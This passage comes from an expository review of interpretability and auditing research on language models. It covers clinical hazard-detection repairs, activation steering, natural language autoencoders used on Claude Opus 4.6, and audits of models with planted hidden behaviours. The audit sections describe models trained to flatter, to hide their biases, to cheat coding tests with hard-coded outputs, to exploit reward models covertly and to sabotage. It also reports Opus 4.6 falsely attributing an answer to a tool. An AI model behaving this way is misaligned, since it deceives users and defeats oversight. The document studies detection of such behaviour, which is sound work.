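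The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. For each case, it had to write whether there was a hazard and what to do about it. It flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent). Yet a probe trained on its layer 23 activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982. The model seemed to already contain the information needed to catch nearly every hazard, so a repair would only have to make the model use it.

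Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUC and the 45 percent of hazards that Qwen's answers caught. However, an AUC measures ranking, while the 45 percent is a detection rate at one threshold. Comparing accuracy is fairer, and by that measure the probe classified 96 percent of the cases correctly and Qwen's answers were right for 70 percent.

### Four attempted repairs

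The first repair used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose developer built in a layer of 33,732 named concepts. The researchers overrode the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. For the second repair, they used a sparse autoencoder on Qwen and set 20 hazard-related latents to the average values those latents had in the cases Qwen had caught.

The other two, activation patching and vector steering, are nearly the same method, applied one layer apart. Both compute the average activation for hazards that Qwen caught, subtract the average for hazards it missed, and scale the difference to length 1. They then add a multiple α of this direction v to the activation at the last token:

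h′ = h + αv

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard latents raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
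| Vector steering, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Vector steering, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than its random control. The version in the table also switched the hazard concepts off, even though the goal was to make the model notice hazards. Steerling had caught 36 percent of the hazards in this test. If each new answer independently had a 36 percent chance of flagging the hazard, rerunning the model would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. The random edit came close to that, correcting 26 misses and losing 29 detections. Running the unedited model twice would show how much of the change, if any, came from the edits.

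Steerling's answers hardly depended on its named concepts. More than 99.9 percent of the concept values were below 0.01, and the selected concepts averaged 0.053 in caught cases and 0.051 in missed ones. Basu and colleagues suspect that most of the model's information bypasses the concept layer.

The sparse autoencoder was a weak test of the method. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 latents on only 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases. An average of 1,455 latents were active on each token, so the representation was not very sparse. Since 3,695 latents were statistically associated with hazards, changing 20 of them may have been too small an edit to matter. Basu and colleagues instead suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. They trained their own dictionary because they knew of none for this model, although Neuronpedia's *Qwen2.5-7B-IT* (2025) lists one released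 the previous September.

The only clear net gains came from the stronger versions of activation patching (11 cases at α = 5) and vector steering (15 cases at α = 10). A random direction did harm at α = 5, so the choice of direction probably matters, but the researchers ran out of computing time for a random control at α = 10. They also tested each direction on the same 144 hazards they used to compute it. Their comparison doesn't count new false alarms among the benign cases, and a direction that simply made Qwen recommend a doctor more often would also correct many misses and spoil few detections.

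### What the probe detected

A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of those contained a hazard. A probe that detected only the source of a case would therefore have an AUC of about 0.83 for hazards.

Basu and colleagues report Qwen's performance on each half, but not the probe's. Still, the overall figure sets a limit on how badly the probe can have done. The 144 hazards and 256 benign cases form 36,864 pairs, and an AUC of 0.982 leaves about 660 of them in the wrong order. Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs in which the physician wrote both cases, the AUC for that half would be about 0.93. So the source of the cases cannot explain the whole result. For the real messages, which form only 2,256 pairs, the same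 calculation guarantees no more than 0.71. (It treats the probe's cross-validated score as a single ranking, so the limits are approximate.)

A high AUC also does not establish that Qwen had identified the dangerous cases. The probe reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the network has barely begun to process the text, so a classifier that only counted words might do about as well. The probe was also trained on the physicians' labels, while Qwen had only a general instruction to look for hazards. Twenty-one of the hazards concerned privacy, which a model without those labels might not classify as a clinical danger.

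Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious messages to a human reviewer. This would avoid editing the model, but a hospital would first need to test the probe on a set of real messages that includes many more than 12 hazards.

### Were the missed hazards really missed?

A program checked whether Qwen had flagged a hazard by searching its answer for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". It counted "contact the patient's healthcare provider" as a miss, although that wording suited Qwen's instructions, which described the message as shared by a care coordinator, not the patient. When scored with a better list of phrases, Qwen caught 105 hazards (73 percent) and missed 39 instead of 79. About half of the misses the researchers were trying to correct may therefore have been acceptable answers in different words.

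Basu and colleagues argue that this does not bias the measured effect of the repairs, because the same program scored the answers before and after. But they also used its scores to compute the steering direction, which may partly represent a way of phrasing advice. In some of the 19 corrections, Qwen may only have switched from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Rescoring the steered answers with the better list would show how many corrections were real.

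The format of an answer can also create or hide failures in much stronger models. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6 percent of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that this figure came from variations of only four written cases, two about asthma attacks and two about a diabetic emergency. They gave the four cases to six frontier models. The failure rate was 17 percent with the original multiple-choice prompt and 50 percent when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words. When they had to answer the same message with a single letter, it was 21 percent.

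All the failures in free text were recommendations to see a doctor within a day or two. Many told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a measurement was bad or symptoms returned. The scale had no category for conditional advice. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma cases needed to go to the emergency department immediately. The asthma rule was easier to judge because the doctors agreed that asthma was dangerous before anyone proposed a repair.

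In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of answer format inside three small open models. They used 60 cases with four possible answers, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Gemma 3 4B was right 55 percent of the time when it had to choose a letter and 72 percent in free text. The larger Gemma 3 12B fell from 82 percent with letters to 72 percent in free text. Qwen3-8B also fell, from 75 to 68 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

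These models process text from left to right, so answer instructions placed after a case cannot change how the model processed the case. Probes on the case text identified emergencies with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. At the point where the model chose its answer letter, the AUC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. A natural language autoencoder, available only for the larger Gemma model, showed a similar pattern. Its descriptions at the end of the case were mainly about medicine, but those at the point where the model chose its answer were mainly about the multiple-choice format.

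In Gemma 3 4B, the fault depended on how letters were matched to options. In 14 cases, the model was right in free text but chose the wrong letter. It typically chose B, a doctor's visit in the next few weeks, when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy to 70 percent and nearly closed the gap between the two formats. Editing the activations, either by removing three latents associated with the answer format or by steering against the direction that separates the formats, changed at most 2 of the 60 answers. The removal altered the activations by only about 0.4 percent on average, so this result doesn't rule out that a stronger edit would work.

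### Stating the cost of a miss

A model can also rank patients correctly and still miss emergencies because its threshold is too high. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this by asking models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If a missed emergency costs C_miss and an unnecessary referral costs C_referral, a model that minimises the expected cost should send the patient to the emergency department when

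p > C_referral / (C_referral + C_miss)

If a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9 percent. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent, and a patient with a 30 percent chance of an emergency would stay at home.

The models ranked the patients well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the prompt stated that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini caught about 50 percent more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. But these emergencies were variations on four cases. On a broader set that included less clear-cut emergencies, the AUCs were 0.88 to 0.94 and the improvement was about 30 percent.

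This suggests that some misses need a clearer instruction rather than a repair to the network. It also limits what Basu and colleagues' results can establish about stronger models. With reasoning switched off or at its minimum, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the stated costs, but GPT-5.4 did respond. Two Claude models moved in the right direction, but less than the prompt required.

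Stronger models still make related mistakes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that, in 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items about cancer care, a model's written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision left it out. This gap is much smaller than the one Basu and colleagues found, but it is between two pieces of text rather than between activations and text. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), clinical agents were consistently better at recognising relevant evidence than at choosing the next action. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models miss needed care and change their advice when a message is reworded in clinically irrelevant ways.

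### Why an edit to an activation spreads

If an editor adds δ to the asthma term of the pneumonia model, the score of every patient with asthma changes by exactly δ and all other scores stay the same. No other term changes, because none takes the asthma term as an input.

Steering changes an activation in the middle of a network, and every later layer works from the result. Suppose a unit in the next layer measures how far the activation h points along a direction u. Before the edit it receives u·h, and after the edit it receives

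u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

The unit is unaffected only if u and v are perpendicular. With superposition, many directions overlap, so an edit meant for one feature usually disturbs others.

The size of the disturbance also varies between patients. Suppose the unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If the edit adds 0.5, one patient's input rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the output stays at zero, while another patient's input rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the output rises to 0.4. The final answer depends on many thousands of such units, so an editor has to run the model on many cases to find out what the edit does. Removing the race latent from the Gemma models required the same kind of check.

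Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how far these effects spread. They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise, refusing a request or disclosing uncertainty, and steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time. Another language model scored the answers on all 67. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering one behaviour significantly changed about 33 others on average, half of those tested. Across the three models, significant changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the learned directions and not simply from disturbing the model.

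The largest pattern in these side effects was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. This could affect the triage results, because a longer answer is more likely to include a phrase that counts as flagging a hazard. Basu and colleagues could check this by comparing the length of Qwen's answers before and after steering.

An auditor can't rule out side effects by checking that two directions are dissimilar. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity score is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot predict these opposite effects. The best similarity measure explained at most 23 percent of the variation. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how an edit would pass through the later layers. For the side effects they predicted to be largest,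 they correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. These forecasts could help an auditor decide what to test.

### Changing the training data

A developer can also change the training text instead of the activations. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, with a model that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 operations, and 438 of the patients left the next day. The notes sometimes contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", which reveal a decision staff have already made.

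The repair had four steps:

1. Train a language model called BioClinicalBERT on the original notes.
2. Use SHAP to find the words that contribute most to its predictions.
3. Mask those words in the training notes if they also appear on a list of discharge-related terms, such as "home" and "tomorrow".
4. Retrain the model with the same settings and test it on unmasked notes.

| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
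|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| Suspect words masked | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Logistic regression on coded records | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.061 |

Precision is the share of predicted next-day discharges that happened, and recall is the share of actual ones that the model predicted. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

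Masking made the model's predictions more cautious and its probabilities more accurate, but the model failed to identify more of the patients who went home. Cho and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable because the model relies less on phrases that reveal the answer. But they did not try masking the same number of random words, so the improvement may not depend on which words they masked. SHAP also could not expose a suspect word that was missing from their list.

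The repair may also be incomplete. In the masked sentence "Likely home [MASK] if pain controlled", the remaining words still suggest the patient is about to leave. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining the pneumonia model has the same weakness. Retraining can also change predictions for patients whose notes never contained a suspect word, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

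The logistic regression in the last row used coded information such as procedures and demographics instead of notes. It ranked patients better than either version of the language model and had the lowest Brier score of the three, but it had the lowest recall. An editor could also correct one of its weights by hand, as with the asthma weight in the pneumonia study.

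## Claude Opus 4.6 answering in the wrong language: from internal signs to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an English message about a sleepless night begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and the model replies in Russian. Anthropic's researchers traced the problem to a mistake in preparing the training data, which makes this the closest parallel to the asthma rule in a frontier model.

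### Turning an activation into text

The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models adapted from the one under investigation. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description of it in four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to rebuild h. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both to reduce the average of

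‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here AV(h) is the description, AR(AV(h)) is the rebuilt activation, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the rebuilt activation is close to h, the description must contain much of the information in h, in some form.

Training has two stages:

1. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token (a word or part of a word). Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and writes notes on what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these notes from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
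2. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions of further activations. The reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from them, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the first stage.

Neither stage checks whether a description accurately describes the model's processing, and the second stage's reward doesn't require readable text. When the researchers skipped the first stage in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

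They measure reconstruction by the share of variance recovered:

1 − E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage scores 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models score 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions therefore lose 20 to 40 percent of the variance. The loss is larger when measured as distance, because variance is a squared quantity. If activations typically lie one unit from the average, the rebuilt ones are off by about 0.45 to 0.63 units. Nobody knows what the missing part contains. The autoencoder also reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, so it can miss information in other layers.

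Recovering a higher share of the variance does not guarantee better descriptions. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder recovered less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find.

### From "Russian" to the training data

Anthropic ran the verbalizer, which it then called an "activation oracle", on every token of the message about vodka. At "next", the sixth word, the verbalizer already described the text as opening with Russian. At "sitting", it described broken English, "likely translated from Russian". The word "vodka" comes later, and when the researchers changed it to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

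They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for names of languages. In each conversation, the language the model eventually answered in appeared persistently, and long before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

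Because these signs appeared early and persisted, the team suspected the training data. Perhaps someone had translated the prompts of conversations in other languages into English but left the answers untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect traces of another language in English text and reply in that language. The team later found training data that matched this description.

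A sparse autoencoder latent for Russia also became active at "next", which supported the reading. This separate support matters because Anthropic had built the verbalizer from an early version of Opus 4.6. If that version had already learned from the faulty pairs, the verbalizer might have inherited a tendency to infer a Russian speaker from translated English, and added "Russian" to the description itself. A latent is a much simpler readout and could not have made that inference.

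The model's guess about the user may have been reasonable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave models essays written in English and asked which of nine languages was each writer's native language. The small model Qwen3-8B did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays, so its activations held clues that it could not use when asked directly. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essays alone. English text can evidently reveal a writer's first language, and translated text may do so too. If so, it was reasonable for Opus 4.6 to pick up traces of Russian, and the fault was that training had taught it to answer in Russian because of them.

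Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, refers to training data "that caused this", but the technical paper describes the data only as corroborating the hypothesis. It does not give the number of faulty pairs or report a model retrained without them. Such retraining would test the cause directly. The evidence is still better than that for the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule, which nobody could check.

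It is harder to judge how much the autoencoder contributed. An engineer who saw Russian answers to English prompts could have run a language detector over the training data and looked for mismatched pairs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the strength of their method is that it needs no question in advance, and the description at "sitting" did mention translation without a prompt to do so. But they did not compare their investigation with one that lacked the tool. (They did make such a comparison on a model with a planted hidden motive, where the descriptions helped.)

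The descriptions helped with a second fault. On one mathematics problem, Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 although its working gave 24. The researchers suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer from its training data and used the autoencoder to investigate.

### The rigged calculation

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a software tool returned. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and falsely attributed that result to the tool.

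Anthropic first found that sparse autoencoder latents for bugs and deception were active, so it investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user. The researchers computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributed to other latents and to the next word. It showed two competing routes to the answer. The stronger route ran from the user's question, where the model had already worked out the sum, through a latent for "ends in 91", while the weaker one ran from the tool's output through a latent for "ends in 92".

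The timing was also evidence against a plan to deceive. The deception latents became active, and descriptions such as "about to complete a deceptive response" appeared, after the model had written 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model detected the discrepancy once it had given the answer. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced questions like "are you sure?", which fits this account.

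The two published versions differ on which tool found the explanation. In the May paper, the descriptions suggest that the model reused its own earlier answer, and the attribution graph confirms it. The February system card draws this explanation from the graph and quotes only the descriptions about deception after the answer. Both methods support the same explanation, but it isn't clear that the descriptions came first.

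Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, set a higher standard for confirmation, treating an attribution graph as a hypothesis until somebody changes the internal state and the output changes as predicted. They cite an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the latent for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Neither account includes the matching test here, which would be to suppress the "ends in 91" latent and see whether the model reports 492.

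A natural language autoencoder does allow this type of test, because people can edit a description and turn it back into an activation. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model's new line ended in "mouse" or "house", although some of these lines were clumsy. So the description had captured something that influenced the rhyme.

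### False statements in the descriptions

Descriptions often contain false statements. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare such claims with the original texts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test of the method, gives the results for Opus 4.6: claims about themes were plausible 64 percent of the time, claims about particular people or things 28 percent, and claims about details 24 percent.

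Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The Russian case did well by both standards, since the user's language is a broad theme and it came up repeatedly. But the descriptions are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer generates them all. A bias that it picked up from Claude's notes in the first stage of training could recur at every token.

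These guides come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's thinking have no similar check. Suppose a description reads "message from a Russian speaker; the model wants to comfort them in their own language". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second half could be false without lowering the score. This is Šekrst and Geld's main objection: reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. They add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and least available for hidden aims, which auditors most want to detect.

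An experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B shows how little an autoencoder's reconstruction quality can reveal about whether its descriptions are true. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another with deliberately false first-stage notes. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in both autoencoders' descriptions of new texts.

| First-stage notes | Variance recovered | Plausible claims after the first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
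|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99 percent of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false notes usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the snippet about the last token recovered 0.67 of the variance. Training did remove content useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every note, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

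This experiment used an older model and little training data, and even its normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. So it doesn't establish that the descriptions of Claude were mostly wrong, but it does mean that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring the effect on reconstruction. For a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. The reconstruction score mostly depended on the general meaning of the text, so a wrong detail usually did not lower it.

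In artificial settings where every fact was known, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false words that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. They appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely reduced the variance recovered. But a paraphrase keeps false claims as well as true ones, so this test could miss the kind of code Dingeto found.

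Better training can remove some of the errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, although they became vague when the researchers applied the reward throughout training. The reward can only cover claims that a judge can check against the text, so its effect on claims about the model's thinking is unknown. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a different, two-stage method to reduce the same kinds of error.

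Training for longer is not a reliable remedy either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every test improved over the first 100 steps, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving, including a test of how well the descriptions revealed when a book was written. The verbalizer had probably replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

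### Behaviour first, explanation second

The language fault and the asthma rule both came from the way people had produced the data the models learned from. Better care had lowered the recorded death rate of asthma patients, and somebody preparing data for Claude had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The pneumonia team found the asthma rule by reading the model, before the rule had affected any patient. With Opus 4.6, by contrast, the researchers first saw answers in the wrong language, an error anyone could recognise, and then used the internal evidence to explain it.

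With this method, it isn't practical to read everything in advance, as one can with a set of graphs. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a conversation of more than about ten thousand tokens. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 250 hours to read the descriptions for one conversation of that length. Other language models can search the descriptions faster, but someone still has to choose which conversations to examine.

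A developer can remove the cause of the wrong-language answers by translating the untranslated answers in the training data or deleting the pairs that contain them. Editing the asthma term doesn't remove the cause, because nobody can go back and give the asthma patients of the 1980s the same care as everyone else. However, repairing the data means retraining and retesting the whole model, which editing the asthma term avoids.

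This investigation could have missed a less obvious fault. Suppose the data had taught Opus 4.6 to give less cautious medical advice, in fluent English, to people it took for Russian speakers. No single answer would look strange enough to make anyone run the autoencoder. If someone did run it, the output "the user is a Russian speaker" might be true and would seem harmless. The asthma rule was this type of fault, because a low predicted risk for one patient with asthma would not have looked odd either.

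## Language models with deliberately planted behaviours

As with the dermatology audit, nobody knows how many faults the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 missed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask of an earlier audit, "Did our audit catch everything?" Researchers can find out how much an auditor misses by planting a fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags on X-rays, and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know about it finds it. The auditor of a language model is now often a language model too, so it is practical to repeat an audit hundreds of times.

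### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of them, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations that display it or documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

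The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations per model with each set of tools, so each benchmark-wide success rate is based on 896 investigations.

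With chat access alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools had another language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the target's answers. One tool had the target continue raw text (58.0 percent), another had it write the user's next message (53.2 percent), and the third supplied the first words of the target's answer (51.6 percent). When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

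The 58.0 percent success rate for text continuation averages very different results from models trained with documents and models trained with conversations. On models trained with documents, the method succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6 percent after the stronger, probably because these models tend to reproduce text like their training documents. Each of the four versions makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so the success rate on models trained with conversations must have averaged about 31 percent.

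Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change activations: two forms of steering, a sparse autoencoder, and two methods that translate activations into words. This is how the five did on average, compared with chat alone:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of activation tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
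| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The last row contains the hardest models, on which no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The first two rows may slightly overstate the activation tools' performance, because the researchers had tuned their tools on six of the fourteen models in each row.

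The scoring is lenient because the investigator gets ten guesses and only one has to be right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the investigator would report a problem in a harmless model. A developer with ten guesses and no known answer to check them against would have to work out which of them, if any, is right.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both one time in four.

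### From evidence to conclusion

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when a user brings up specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed the latents active on 50 general prompts, including latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

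The researchers had tuned the tool on this model, among others, but other tools did better on it. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to success in 14 of 16 runs. Two of the prompt-generating tools each led to success in 15.

Another model cheats on programming problems that have no solution. It writes code that only returns the expected answers to the test cases, and presents this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder again provided a relevant clue, a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating.

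Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. The asthma rule had no such gap, because it showed both the variable and the direction of its effect, and a physician could see at a glance that this was unsafe. The label on the programming latent gives only a subject, which is about as informative as being told that a pneumonia model uses asthma somehow. To find the fault from that label, the investigator would have had to guess what the model might do wrong with programming problems and then give it an unsolvable one.

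Investigators can misread written evidence as well as activations. Another model becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Written summaries of test conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

Evidence can also distract an investigator from more useful work. The summaries came from Petri, a program in which one language model invents scenarios to test another. When the investigator read them, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. One planted behaviour is to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The investigator found it in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but only 37 of 64 with the summaries. The summaries did help with a model that defers to users who are wrong, where success rose from 17 to 41 of 64. Steering the models towards honesty was worse still, and lowered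 overall success from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

### Planted medical biases

The closest planted equivalent of the asthma rule comes from Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to make one of three errors on medical exam questions: diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, choose aggressive treatment if the patient is young, or choose a low dose if the patient is Asian. An auditing model started with ten of the trained model's answers, five of which involved the bias or a matched case without the trigger, and could then write its own cases. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models this way, three times with each set of tools.

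The auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. This largely matched how often the models cited each attribute in their written reasoning. When they gave a biased answer, they cited the patient's race 79 percent of the time, sex 44 percent, and age only 9 percent.

Activation tools made this difference larger. All three that Wang and colleagues tried helped with race, while honesty steering worsened the results for age. One race case involved the right starting dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, returned "Asians" and "ethnicity" along with "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". These words resemble the asthma rule more than a latent's label does, because they include both the group and the direction of the error. With this readout, the auditor's average score for that model rose from 3.44 to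 4.44.

In one age case, the patient was taking valproic acid, but the steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor suspected that the model linked bipolar disorder to lithium, and in one run it used its whole budget on that idea. It never tested the patient's age in the steered runs, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

A single answer gives little reason to suspect the age bias, since aggressive treatment is sometimes right for a young patient. The auditor could have exposed the bias by writing the same case twice with different ages. The auditor had 15 turns for such tests but used only 3.4 on average without activation tools.

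### A model that exploited its reward model

A reward model is trained to predict which answers people will rate highly, and developers use its scores to train language models. If it has a flaw, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, the language model can learn to exploit it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, built a model that does this systematically. They trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford paper that lists 52 such flaws, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them without revealing why. It also exploited flaws that were left out of this second round of training. Four teams audited the model without knowing any of this, and three of them found its hidden objective of exploiting reward model flaws.

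In a later version of this test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. It succeeded only if its report established that the target knew of its odd habits as documented flaws in reward models; listing the habits was not enough. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

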